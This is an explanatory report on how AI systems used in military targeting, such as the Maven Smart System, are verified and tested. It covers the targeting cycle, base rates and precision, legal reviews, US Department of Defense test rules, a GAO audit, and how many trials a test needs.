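# Verifying military AI used in targeting: audit trails, explanations, red teams and tests across groups of people

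## What is being verified, and what counts as verification?

In targeting, armed forces choose and rank what to attack and match a weapon or other response to each choice. Over the past decade, several forces have begun using artificial intelligence to pick out vehicles in drone video, merge reports from many sensors, rank possible targets and draft plans for striking them. "Targeting-relevant AI" means any AI software whose output can affect whom or what a force attacks, whether or not a person gives the final approval.

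A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War in official documents of 2026. Its user base grew from about 50,000 people in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In the same article, Stanley, the department's AI chief, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. He had already told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and he wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), "The question now is not whether it works." But his figures for the war measure speed, volume and take-up, and don't show how many strikes hit the right target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence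 that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm.

### From sensor to strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American targeting process as a six-phase cycle, though the phases overlap in practice. A commander first states objectives and the criteria that a target must meet. Analysts then detect a possible target, such as a warehouse that may hold missiles, in imagery or intercepted signals. They work out what it is and what it does for the enemy, nominate it for further study, and build a folder of evidence until it qualifies for a list of candidate targets.

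Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, which means checking whether the analysts have described the warehouse correctly. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may have civilian as well as military uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. A board then validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

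Subordinate commanders propose validated targets for a given period, and the joint force commander approves a ranked list. Specialists match weapons to each target and estimate collateral damage. Units plan and carry out the attack, and afterwards staff assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. Throughout, the force keeps a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places.

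That is deliberate targeting, which needs time. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, also describes dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. The same doubts about identity and law arise there, but staff have much less time to settle them. Air Force doctrine describes all targeting as "inherently estimative and anticipatory", which makes it hard to test, because a test needs a known right answer and in war staff often lack one before the strike and sometimes after it.

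### Where AI enters

AI can be used at almost every step of targeting. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judged that using it to set overall goals was still mostly an aspiration. They saw its current and near-future uses in identifying targets, carrying out attacks and assessing the results.

Image recognition comes first. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. Data fusion then puts those detections on one map with radar, signals intelligence and other feeds. The installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. When the user selects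 a detected target, the software lists available strike assets and can rank them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the attack from the same screen. Ranking can also apply to people. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that nominate someone as a possible target because his pattern of daily life resembles that of known suspects.

Large language models do a different kind of work, closer to a staff officer's. In Maven, they answer questions about uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. Any mistakes the detector made carry over into a ranking or plan based on its detections, and a written plan has no yellow box for an analyst to check.

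All of these normally serve as decision-support systems, which organise information or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Which category a system falls into depends partly on its settings. For example, the US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

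Blanchard and Bruun explain that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an attack follows unless something stops it, whereas if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, an attack follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Testing only the software therefore leaves out whether users notice wrong outputs and reject them, which also determines the result. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, makes them less likely to do so, as does speed. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS offers this as a measure of productivity, but it also means far fewer people are in a position to spot an error. DoD policy still requires humans to select every target,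 but after the accidental US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, Defense One (2026) argued that Maven lets the process run faster than people can validate its steps.

### Verification, validation, testing and legal review

Engineers use "verification" and "validation" for separate checks, and a system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a contract calls for software that finds 95% of the trucks in daytime drone video. Engineers verify the software by checking whether it meets that requirement, and validate it by checking whether the requirement suits the real task. If the unit flies mostly at night, or needs to know which trucks carry rockets, the software may be the wrong tool even if it meets the requirement. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines validation "from the perspective of the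 specific intended use", so validating a system for one job does not establish that it is valid for another.

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the formal process that produces the evidence for both checks, and DoD Manual 5000.101 sets rules for it. Testing means measuring a system, and evaluation means judging from those measurements whether it is fit for use.

Legal review is a separate exercise. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to examine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty plainly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear whether the duty covers decision-support software, though the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that it extends to software that forms part of a weapon platform or influences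 how forces use their weapons.

A favourable review can also become outdated if the system's function changes. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) give the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video. Operators later experimented with it and began using it for targeting. They think such a change calls for a new review. It also invalidates the earlier validation, because the testers had a different intended use in mind.

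When targeting staff talk about validating a target, they mean a step in the approval process, not any of the above. A general's statement that humans validate every target can therefore be true even if nobody has ever validated the software.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

A detector that sorts objects into "valid target" and "not a valid target" can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert on something that is not a valid target, and a false negative is a valid target that the detector missed. Two measures summarise its results: recall, the share of valid targets that it finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

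A hypothetical detector has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every hundred objects that are not targets. It scans 100,000 objects, of which one in 1,000 is a valid target.

| | Valid target | Not a valid target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 1,094, or about 9%. More than ten alerts in every eleven are wrong. The cause is the base rate, the share of valid targets among everything that the detector looks at: 1% of a very large number of harmless objects far exceeds 95% of a small number of targets. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*,

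precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Overall accuracy hides all of this. The detector in the table is right about 99.0% of objects, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9%. The DoD guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always forecasts no attack, which would be "99.99999 percent accurate but useless".

The formula also shows how an honestly run test can overstate a detector's precision in the field. If one in ten vehicles on the test range is a valid target, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, reaches a precision of 91%. For precision to reach even 50% at the field's base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 1,050. Developers can cut false positives by raising the alert threshold, but the detector then misses more real targets. The guidebook therefore tells testers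 to ask the military users how much each kind of error matters to them.

A person reviewing the 1,094 alerts at one minute each would need about 18 hours. A good reviewer might reject nine in ten of the false alerts and keep every true one. About 100 false alerts would then remain beside the 95 true ones, so roughly half of what the reviewer approved would still be wrong. Even that assumes the reviewer can see something that the detector could not pick up. If both depend on the same blurred frame, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the review will add little. The reviewer also never sees the five targets that the detector missed. Human approval is useful only to the extent that someone has measured how often reviewers catch errors at the pace they must work and with the information they have on the job.

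The error that endangers civilians depends on what the software is looking for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, whose AI tools can search data for signs of civilians near a target. A false negative is the dangerous error for such a tool, because it means the tool has missed civilians who are there.

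### The legal duties behind the tests

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on those who plan and decide attacks. Distinction requires them to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. They must check that the target is what it seems, choose means and methods that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. People and states hold these duties and cannot transfer them to a machine.

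Tests bear most directly on distinction, because a false positive is close to, though not the same as, a failure of distinction. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, imagines a convoy of identical commercial pickups in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A detector could correctly label every truck "pickup" without settling whether any of them is a lawful target, because that depends on how the truck is used. Callahan proposes testing against thousands of such ambiguous scenes, which helps only if the testers know the true answer for each.

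The sources disagree on proportionality. Callahan, who works at Scale AI, a company that develops AI benchmarks, accepts that no accuracy score can capture it. He proposes simulated scenarios that show whether a planning system offers less harmful options, such as a smaller munition or another angle of attack, and whether it advises against a strike when the harm would be excessive. Assaad and Dorsey say that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. Both have a point about different parts of the problem. A tester can check an estimate of how many people are in a building against a count, and can check whether a planner listed the smaller munition. But whether harm is "excessive" is a judgement about a particular attack, and testers can't calculate precision or recall without agreed correct answers.

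Verifying precautions requires both tests and records. Tests can show how reliable a check is and how long it takes, but only a record of the operation can establish whether a commander allowed the time for it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a detector flags a pickup as a rocket launcher, an analyst approves the target, and the strike kills a family. This raises four questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

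An audit trail is a tamper-evident record of inputs, model versions, outputs and human actions, used to verify what happened. It might show that an analyst had an alert on screen for eight seconds and that engineers had updated the model the day before, but it would not show what in an image set off the alert.

To learn why, investigators need an instrumented explanation, which engineers generate from the system's recorded internal state and can check against that record. Investigators might find that a ladder on the roof drove the score. They still wouldn't know whether an enemy could exploit this weakness by strapping ladders to civilian trucks to draw fire or by disguising real launchers. Repeatable red teaming measures what an enemy could do. Testers play the adversary under fixed scenarios, budgets and scoring, so that another team can rerun the attack on the next version of the model.

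A system that resists every decoy might still mistake herders for fighters more often than it mistakes townspeople. A demographic stress test checks for this by measuring error rates separately for different groups of people, in poor light and at long range as well as in easy conditions. The family's relatives would still need a log to learn whether anyone looked at the truck a second time before the strike, because the test only produces rates over many cases.

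## What testing do military rules already require?

Armed forces have published many rules for AI, some more binding than others. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Inside the US Department of Defense, directives, instructions and manuals bind the services and their staff, though the department can amend them or grant exceptions. Guidebooks give advice that programme managers can ignore. Ethical principles state aims, which testers must act on only where a binding document turns them into tasks. The American rules are the most detailed of those made public. They call for parts of all four kinds of evidence, but the main test manual does not cover generative AI, such as Maven's language models.

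### The test manual

That manual is DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. In operational testing, a military test agency checks whether users can do their job with a system under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing assesses how well the system withstands attack and, for a weapon, how lethal it is.

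The manual applies to any tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI and that the department buys through its acquisition system. This includes software that only draws boxes on a video feed, with no weapon attached. The manual also covers special-access programmes, which are secret and require specific permission on top of a security clearance. These programmes must be tested too, though the public may never see the results.

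Some of its strictest provisions concern data. For example, a contractor building a truck detector trains the model on one set of images and tunes it with a second set from the same population. The contractor and testers share a third set for measuring the finished model's performance. The testers also keep an independent test set that has no images in common with the others and that the contractor never sees. Developers who know the test images can adjust a model, even unintentionally, until it does well on those images and badly on others. The independent set must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for faulty inputs.

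The independent set could in principle consist entirely of computer-made images, because the manual allows "real data, synthetic data, or both" and sets no minimum share of real imagery. Test plans must state which data are synthetic, so a careful reader could discount the results accordingly.

The rules on planning require the plan to come with a model card and a data card, although another passage asks for them only "as necessary". A model card describes what a model is for, how it performed under various conditions and what its limits are. A data card describes where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them. The plan must also give accuracy, precision and recall, but each programme sets its own thresholds for passing. Testers do not have to calculate precision at the base rate they expect in the field, which is the calculation that showed most alerts from a detector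 with 95% recall were wrong. The rules only suggest a related check, measuring how closely the test data resemble the operational environment.

Testers must evaluate interpretability, or how well people can interpret the model's decisions. They must also test whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. These tests help show whether a reviewer would catch a false alert on a pickup truck. They provide little evidence about whether explanations are true, because users can find a false explanation easy to follow. The Department of Defense manual contains no test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output.

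The manual does not require testers to measure error rates separately for different groups of people, such as herders and townspeople. Testers must evaluate a system against the department's five ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be "equitable", defined as fair and unbiased. But the passage that mentions tracking bias only describes what testing "may include", and it lists bias next to variance and instability. Statisticians use "bias" and "variance" for two sources of a model's prediction error, neither of which concerns fairness to groups. The drafters could have meant "bias" in this sense or in the sense of unfairness.

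The manual sets clearer requirements for adversarial testing. Live-fire tests must include evasion, in which an enemy manipulates inputs to fool the system, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with data so that the model learns the wrong thing. They must also include attempts to extract information from the system, and testers must consider attacks on its sensors. The manual calls for simulations that can replicate a given scenario and for automated testing wherever possible, both of which would help a second team repeat a test. It doesn't specify how much effort the attackers may use or how to score them, so two programmes could both find a detector robust even if one tried to fool it for a week and the other for a year.

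Testing duties continue after a system is fielded. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new testing, and each test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. Test organisations must make it possible to detect drift promptly, and must support ways to shut a system off or return to an earlier version when it performs badly. They must also document unexpected outcomes and keep track of data and model versions. After the strike on the family's pickup, those records might help investigators establish which model had been running. They would not show what the analyst had on screen or for how long, because the manual governs tests and does not require a log of each operational decision.

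Testers can't do this work without looking inside the contractor's product, so programme managers must secure access to training data, trained models and technical specifications. Exceptions are possible, but for programmes on a special oversight list they need approval from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff the department cut sharply in 2025.

### The exclusion of generative AI

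The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes large language models. The department promised to update it once test procedures for these types of AI matured, but the December 2024 edition gives no date. The department evidently considered the problem of testing them, because test plans must allow for "hallucinations", meaning generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

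The manual covers only part of a product like Maven. It applies to the detector that finds a launcher in a video, but excludes the language model that reads the detections and proposes a course of action, although a commander may be more likely to act on a written plan than on a yellow box around a detected object. A strict tester could argue that the language model is still covered, because the manual also requires testers to consider the combined results of all the models in a system. A programme manager in a hurry could cite the plain wording of the exclusion. The department's general rules for operational testing presumably apply either way, but without AI-specific steps such as withheld test data.

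### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to make failures rarer and less harmful. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the weapons must go through rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need that senior review.

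It is hard to tell how much scrutiny the directive has produced. The first edition dates from November 2012, but a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). After the 2023 revision, a senior official told DefenseScoop that the department had started the new process but that he might not be able to discuss it because it was classified. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a go/no-go flowchart and a working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, saw these mostly as clarifications, with no major new limits on development.

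On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by early September) and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and the January 2023 text appears to remain the latest public version.

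An important question for targeting is whether the revised directive covers software that helps choose targets but doesn't fire weapons. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system, and says this would require a new definition. Just Security argues for tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Under the 2023 wording, the same detector could face senior review when engineers build it into an autonomous drone but none when it feeds a target list that a small staff approves very quickly, even though the second use could easily affect more people.

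In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to Congress's annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A rule about who must decide does not by itself produce evidence about the quality of the software's output, which the person deciding may have only seconds to judge.

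### Legal reviews under Article 36

The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I comes from a treaty, so a defence minister cannot waive it. The article sets no test method or maximum error rate, and the state does not have to publish the result. Lawyers reviewing a detector therefore depend on whatever evidence the engineers give them. If the engineers measured recall only on a desert range in daylight, the lawyers can do little more than approve the system for those conditions or ask for more tests.

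The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own policy. The United Kingdom and most other NATO members are parties. The doubt Blanchard and Bruun raised about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare applies even to them. A state that decides that such software does not count could adopt a system for ranking targets without an Article 36 review.

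### Principles, guidebooks and allied rules

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under them, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 lines of effort. The test manual requires testers to evaluate whether systems follow the principles, but the principles set no thresholds. "Traceable", for example, mainly concerns auditable methods, data sources and design documents, so a programme could satisfy it by documenting how engineers built a model, without recording how anyone used it in a strike.

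The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing (testing done while engineers are still building a system) is only advice, as is a companion on autonomous systems. The guidebook advises programmes to ask their military users how much each kind of error matters to them, but no rule requires it.

Britain's nearest counterpart to the American rules is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry and the armed forces must follow. It puts into practice five ethical principles, including understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm, and it makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. The policy covers defence AI as a whole, unlike the American manual, which is a procedure for testers.

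NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One combines explainability with traceability, and another concerns bias. The alliance set up a review board the following year and asked it to develop a certification standard. The principles are a political commitment, and each ally still decides how to test its own systems. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that grew out of the first REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, has even less formal power. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, recommends building legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the design stage onwards, but governments don't have to adopt the recommendation.

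### The turn to speed in 2026

In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the strategy put the department on a wartime footing and called for an "AI first" fighting force. It set new timelines for AI development and directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. Under its new interpretation of "responsible", the department was to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and to treat objectivity as a primary criterion when buying a model.

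The strategy's supporters would say that delay is also dangerous, because rivals are investing heavily in military AI. They can also point out that the older policy treated safety as compatible with speed. According to GAO, the 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 similarly combined faster adoption with a promise that fielded systems would be "robust, steerable, controllable".

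Critics of NSPM-11 doubted that the two aims would carry equal weight. The memorandum replaced the Biden-era NSM-25, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the change a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Two experts gave a more mixed assessment in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, but they also noted that NSPM-11 revoked some Biden-era restrictions.

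These objections mostly concern governance and rights. For testing, the more immediate worry is how the department measures success. Metrics of mission impact, such as targets processed per day, can improve while a detector's precision stays at 9%. The strategy did not by itself repeal Manual 5000.101 or Directive 3000.09. But Hegseth also directed the department's AI office to align existing AI policy guidance with the strategy, so it is unclear how much of the older guidance will remain.

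### What the auditors found

GAO published its report on 14 October 2026, after an audit that had begun in September 2024. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, it surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agencies for defence intelligence, geospatial intelligence and threat reduction. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. Such software usually runs on language models, which the test manual excludes.

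EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that four of the survey's ten respondents said no requirements for their case matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, six priorities from 2021 for putting the ethical principles into practice. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. The formal structures looked better. Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

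GAO warned that the ten cases it surveyed cannot represent the whole department. Officials had counted 378 use cases by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of the known ones. The answers are self-reported, cover requirements and plans, and include no error rates. A respondent who found no requirement matching the tenets may still have had a contract that demanded 95% recall.

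The answers about monitoring are harder to explain away, because the manual had already required monitoring plans for six months when the survey opened. Some of the three systems may have been generative, which the manual doesn't cover, or too early in development to have a plan. Even so, a respondent who knows a system well enough to answer questions about it should know whether anyone will monitor its outputs. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, but the survey closed about five months before the new strategy, so its figures describe the department before Hegseth told it to speed up.

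The central office that should help with all this had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from 2022 were still incomplete. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that collaboration would have eased problems they had during the gap. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the office's workforce needs, and the department agreed to both.

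Bot Mutiny quotes two responses that relate directly to the test manual. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where much targeting work takes place. An Air Force respondent said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The manual covers secret programmes and requires programme managers to obtain that kind of information, but some of the people responsible for AI lacked the tools or the access while these requirements existed.

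### The four kinds of evidence under the rules

The "required" column below comes from Manual 5000.101, so it does not apply to generative AI. The "absent" column refers to the American rules.

| Evidence | Required | Advised, or stated as a principle | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Version tracking for data and models; notes of unexpected behaviour | Traceability (US and NATO principles) | Tamper-evident log of outputs and human actions in operations |
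| Instrumented explanation | Evaluation of whether users can interpret and predict the system | Explainability (NATO); understanding (UK) | Check of an explanation against the system's recorded state |
| Repeatable red teaming | Tests of evasion and data poisoning; simulations that can replicate scenarios | Tracking of model performance under attack during training | Fixed budgets for attackers and common scoring |
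| Demographic stress test | General evaluation of whether the system is "equitable" | Tracking of "bias" in model tests (US); bias mitigation (UK and NATO) | Error rates for separate groups of people, in hard conditions as well as easy ones |

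## How many tests are enough, and how long do results hold?

The American test manual lets each programme set its own pass mark. A pass mark such as "no more than one false alert per 1,000 harmless objects" means little unless we know how many separate objects the testers tried and whether the model or the conditions have changed since the test.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose testers show a detector *n* harmless trucks, each chosen independently of the others, and it flags none of them. Its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the detector handles one truck correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* trucks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

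(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Small tests prove very little by this measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, puts the bound at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean independent trials needed |
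|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Supporting a claim that a system fails no more than 1 in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The truck detector described earlier needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,050 for even half of its alerts in the field to be right. To support a claim that it met that rate, testers would have to show it about 3,150 harmless objects without a false alert.

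How much a test with no failures should reassure anyone depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for 520-prompt tests of AI models, and the same arithmetic applies to a detector. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of passing 520 trials without a failure, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart. The same test is quite informative about failures that happen about once in 100 trials, because a system with that failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once.

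### Confidence intervals

Most detectors make some errors in testing, so testers report a measured rate with a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. If a detector finds 95 of 100 valid targets, the exact interval for its recall is 88.7% to 98.4%. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the interval is 93.5% to 96.3%. Neither result establishes that recall is at least 95%. To demonstrate 95%, a contractor needs a detector with recall well above that, or a very large test if recall is only slightly above it.

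Comparisons between two systems need even more data. In an example from *Physical AI*, two systems succeed in 60% and 70% of 20 trials each, a difference that may be pure chance. Test reports should also state whether their bounds allow for error in one direction or both. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower bound on the success rate is 86.1% with one direction and 83.2% with both.

Measuring recall takes a lot of footage because valid targets are rare. If one object in 1,000 is a valid target, testers would have to film about a million objects to capture 1,000 targets, so they stage targets on a range instead. Staging works for measuring recall but overstates precision, as the earlier example showed.

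### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

All these figures assume independent trials, and video frames are not independent. If a detector mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the angle, light and background have hardly changed. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For *N* frames in groups of *m*, with a within-group correlation of ρ,

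effective trials ≈ *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here a group is one sortie (a single flight). The correlation is 0 if frames from the same sortie are no more alike in their results than frames from different sorties, and 1 if all frames from the same sortie give the same result. Suppose testers collect 100 frames from each of 30 sorties, 3,000 in total, and the correlation is only 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the frames are worth about 275 independent trials. If the testers find no failures, the result supports a failure rate of at most 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% they would get by counting every frame as an independent trial.

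Filming for longer on each sortie barely helps, because with 30 sorties and this correlation, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 300, however many frames the drone records. At 100 frames per sortie, testers would need about 327 sorties to get the equivalent of 3,000 independent trials.

Testers seldom know the correlation between failures, and they cannot estimate it from a test with no failures. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, therefore recommends treating the number of independent groups as the main measure of sample size.

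Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, showed how much results can depend on what counts as one trial. They tested detectors that find cars in laser scans from two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They set a threshold for discarding uncertain detections under one condition, such as clear weather, and checked whether it still kept errors below a limit under another, such as rain. When they counted each frame as a trial, 168 of their 240 checks gave a definite answer. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, only 5 did. They used 150 nuScenes recordings for validation, but needed 299 just to set a threshold for a 1% limit. Even those 150 may not all be independent, because several recordings can come from the same drive. Thirty sorties over one range in one week, past the same six trucks, would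 not be thirty independent trials either.

### Covering the operating envelope

A large test can still mislead if it contains the wrong mix of conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but their results don't show how accurate the classifier would be in use. A truck detector tested mostly in daylight has the same problem if the unit using it flies mostly at night.

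Combinatorial testing has a different aim, which is to find failures that appear only when conditions combine. Suppose a detector must work by day and night, in dry weather and rain, and in desert and towns. That makes eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of conditions:

- day, dry, desert
- day, rain, town
- night, dry, town
- night, rain, desert

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of settings. However, the four tests above don't include a rainy night in a town, and passing all four gives almost no information about how often the detector fails. Wiesbrock points out that testers can't get a valid failure rate from such results unless they also know how common each condition is.

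The enemy partly decides how often a system faces each condition. If a detector is weak on rainy nights, the enemy can move its launchers then. It is therefore safer to show that the failure rate is below a limit in every combination of conditions, because it will then be below that limit however often each combination occurs. For a 1% limit and eight combinations, showing this with 95% confidence for each takes 299 trials without a failure per combination, or 2,392 in all. Having 95% confidence in all eight claims together takes 505 per combination, or 4,040 in all.

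Patel and Jung's results suggest that the extra work is necessary, although those below count frames and so overstate the evidence. On KITTI, 34% of all detections at close range were wrong, against 76% at long range. On nuScenes, they set a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of accepted detections that were wrong below 10%. That share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. AUROC, a standard summary score for how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, so a programme that reported only that score would have missed the problem. Where a threshold carried over from another condition still met a 1% limit, it did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. A low false-alert rate is therefore not evidence of good performance unless testers also report recall.

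Even listing the conditions is harder for armed forces than for carmakers. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that engineers can specify weather, road types and speeds for a car fairly well in advance, whereas an opponent actively changes the setting in which a command system works.

### What simulation can replace

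Simulators can run far more trials than a test range can, including ones too dangerous or too rare to stage. The Department of Defense guidebook quotes advice to explore thousands of cases in simulation, then run live tests to check that real behaviour matches, especially at the extremes. This is a good use of simulation because a simulated failure gives testers something specific to check on the range.

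A clean result in simulation is much weaker evidence than one in real-world tests. A million clean runs would show that the detector fails at most three times in a million in the simulator, but they wouldn't test anything the simulator leaves out. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: false confidence, when the simulator is easier than reality, and false alarms, when a failure occurs only in the simulator. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation caught about 67% of the disturbances that made a physical robot fail. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but drove the real robot out of bounds.

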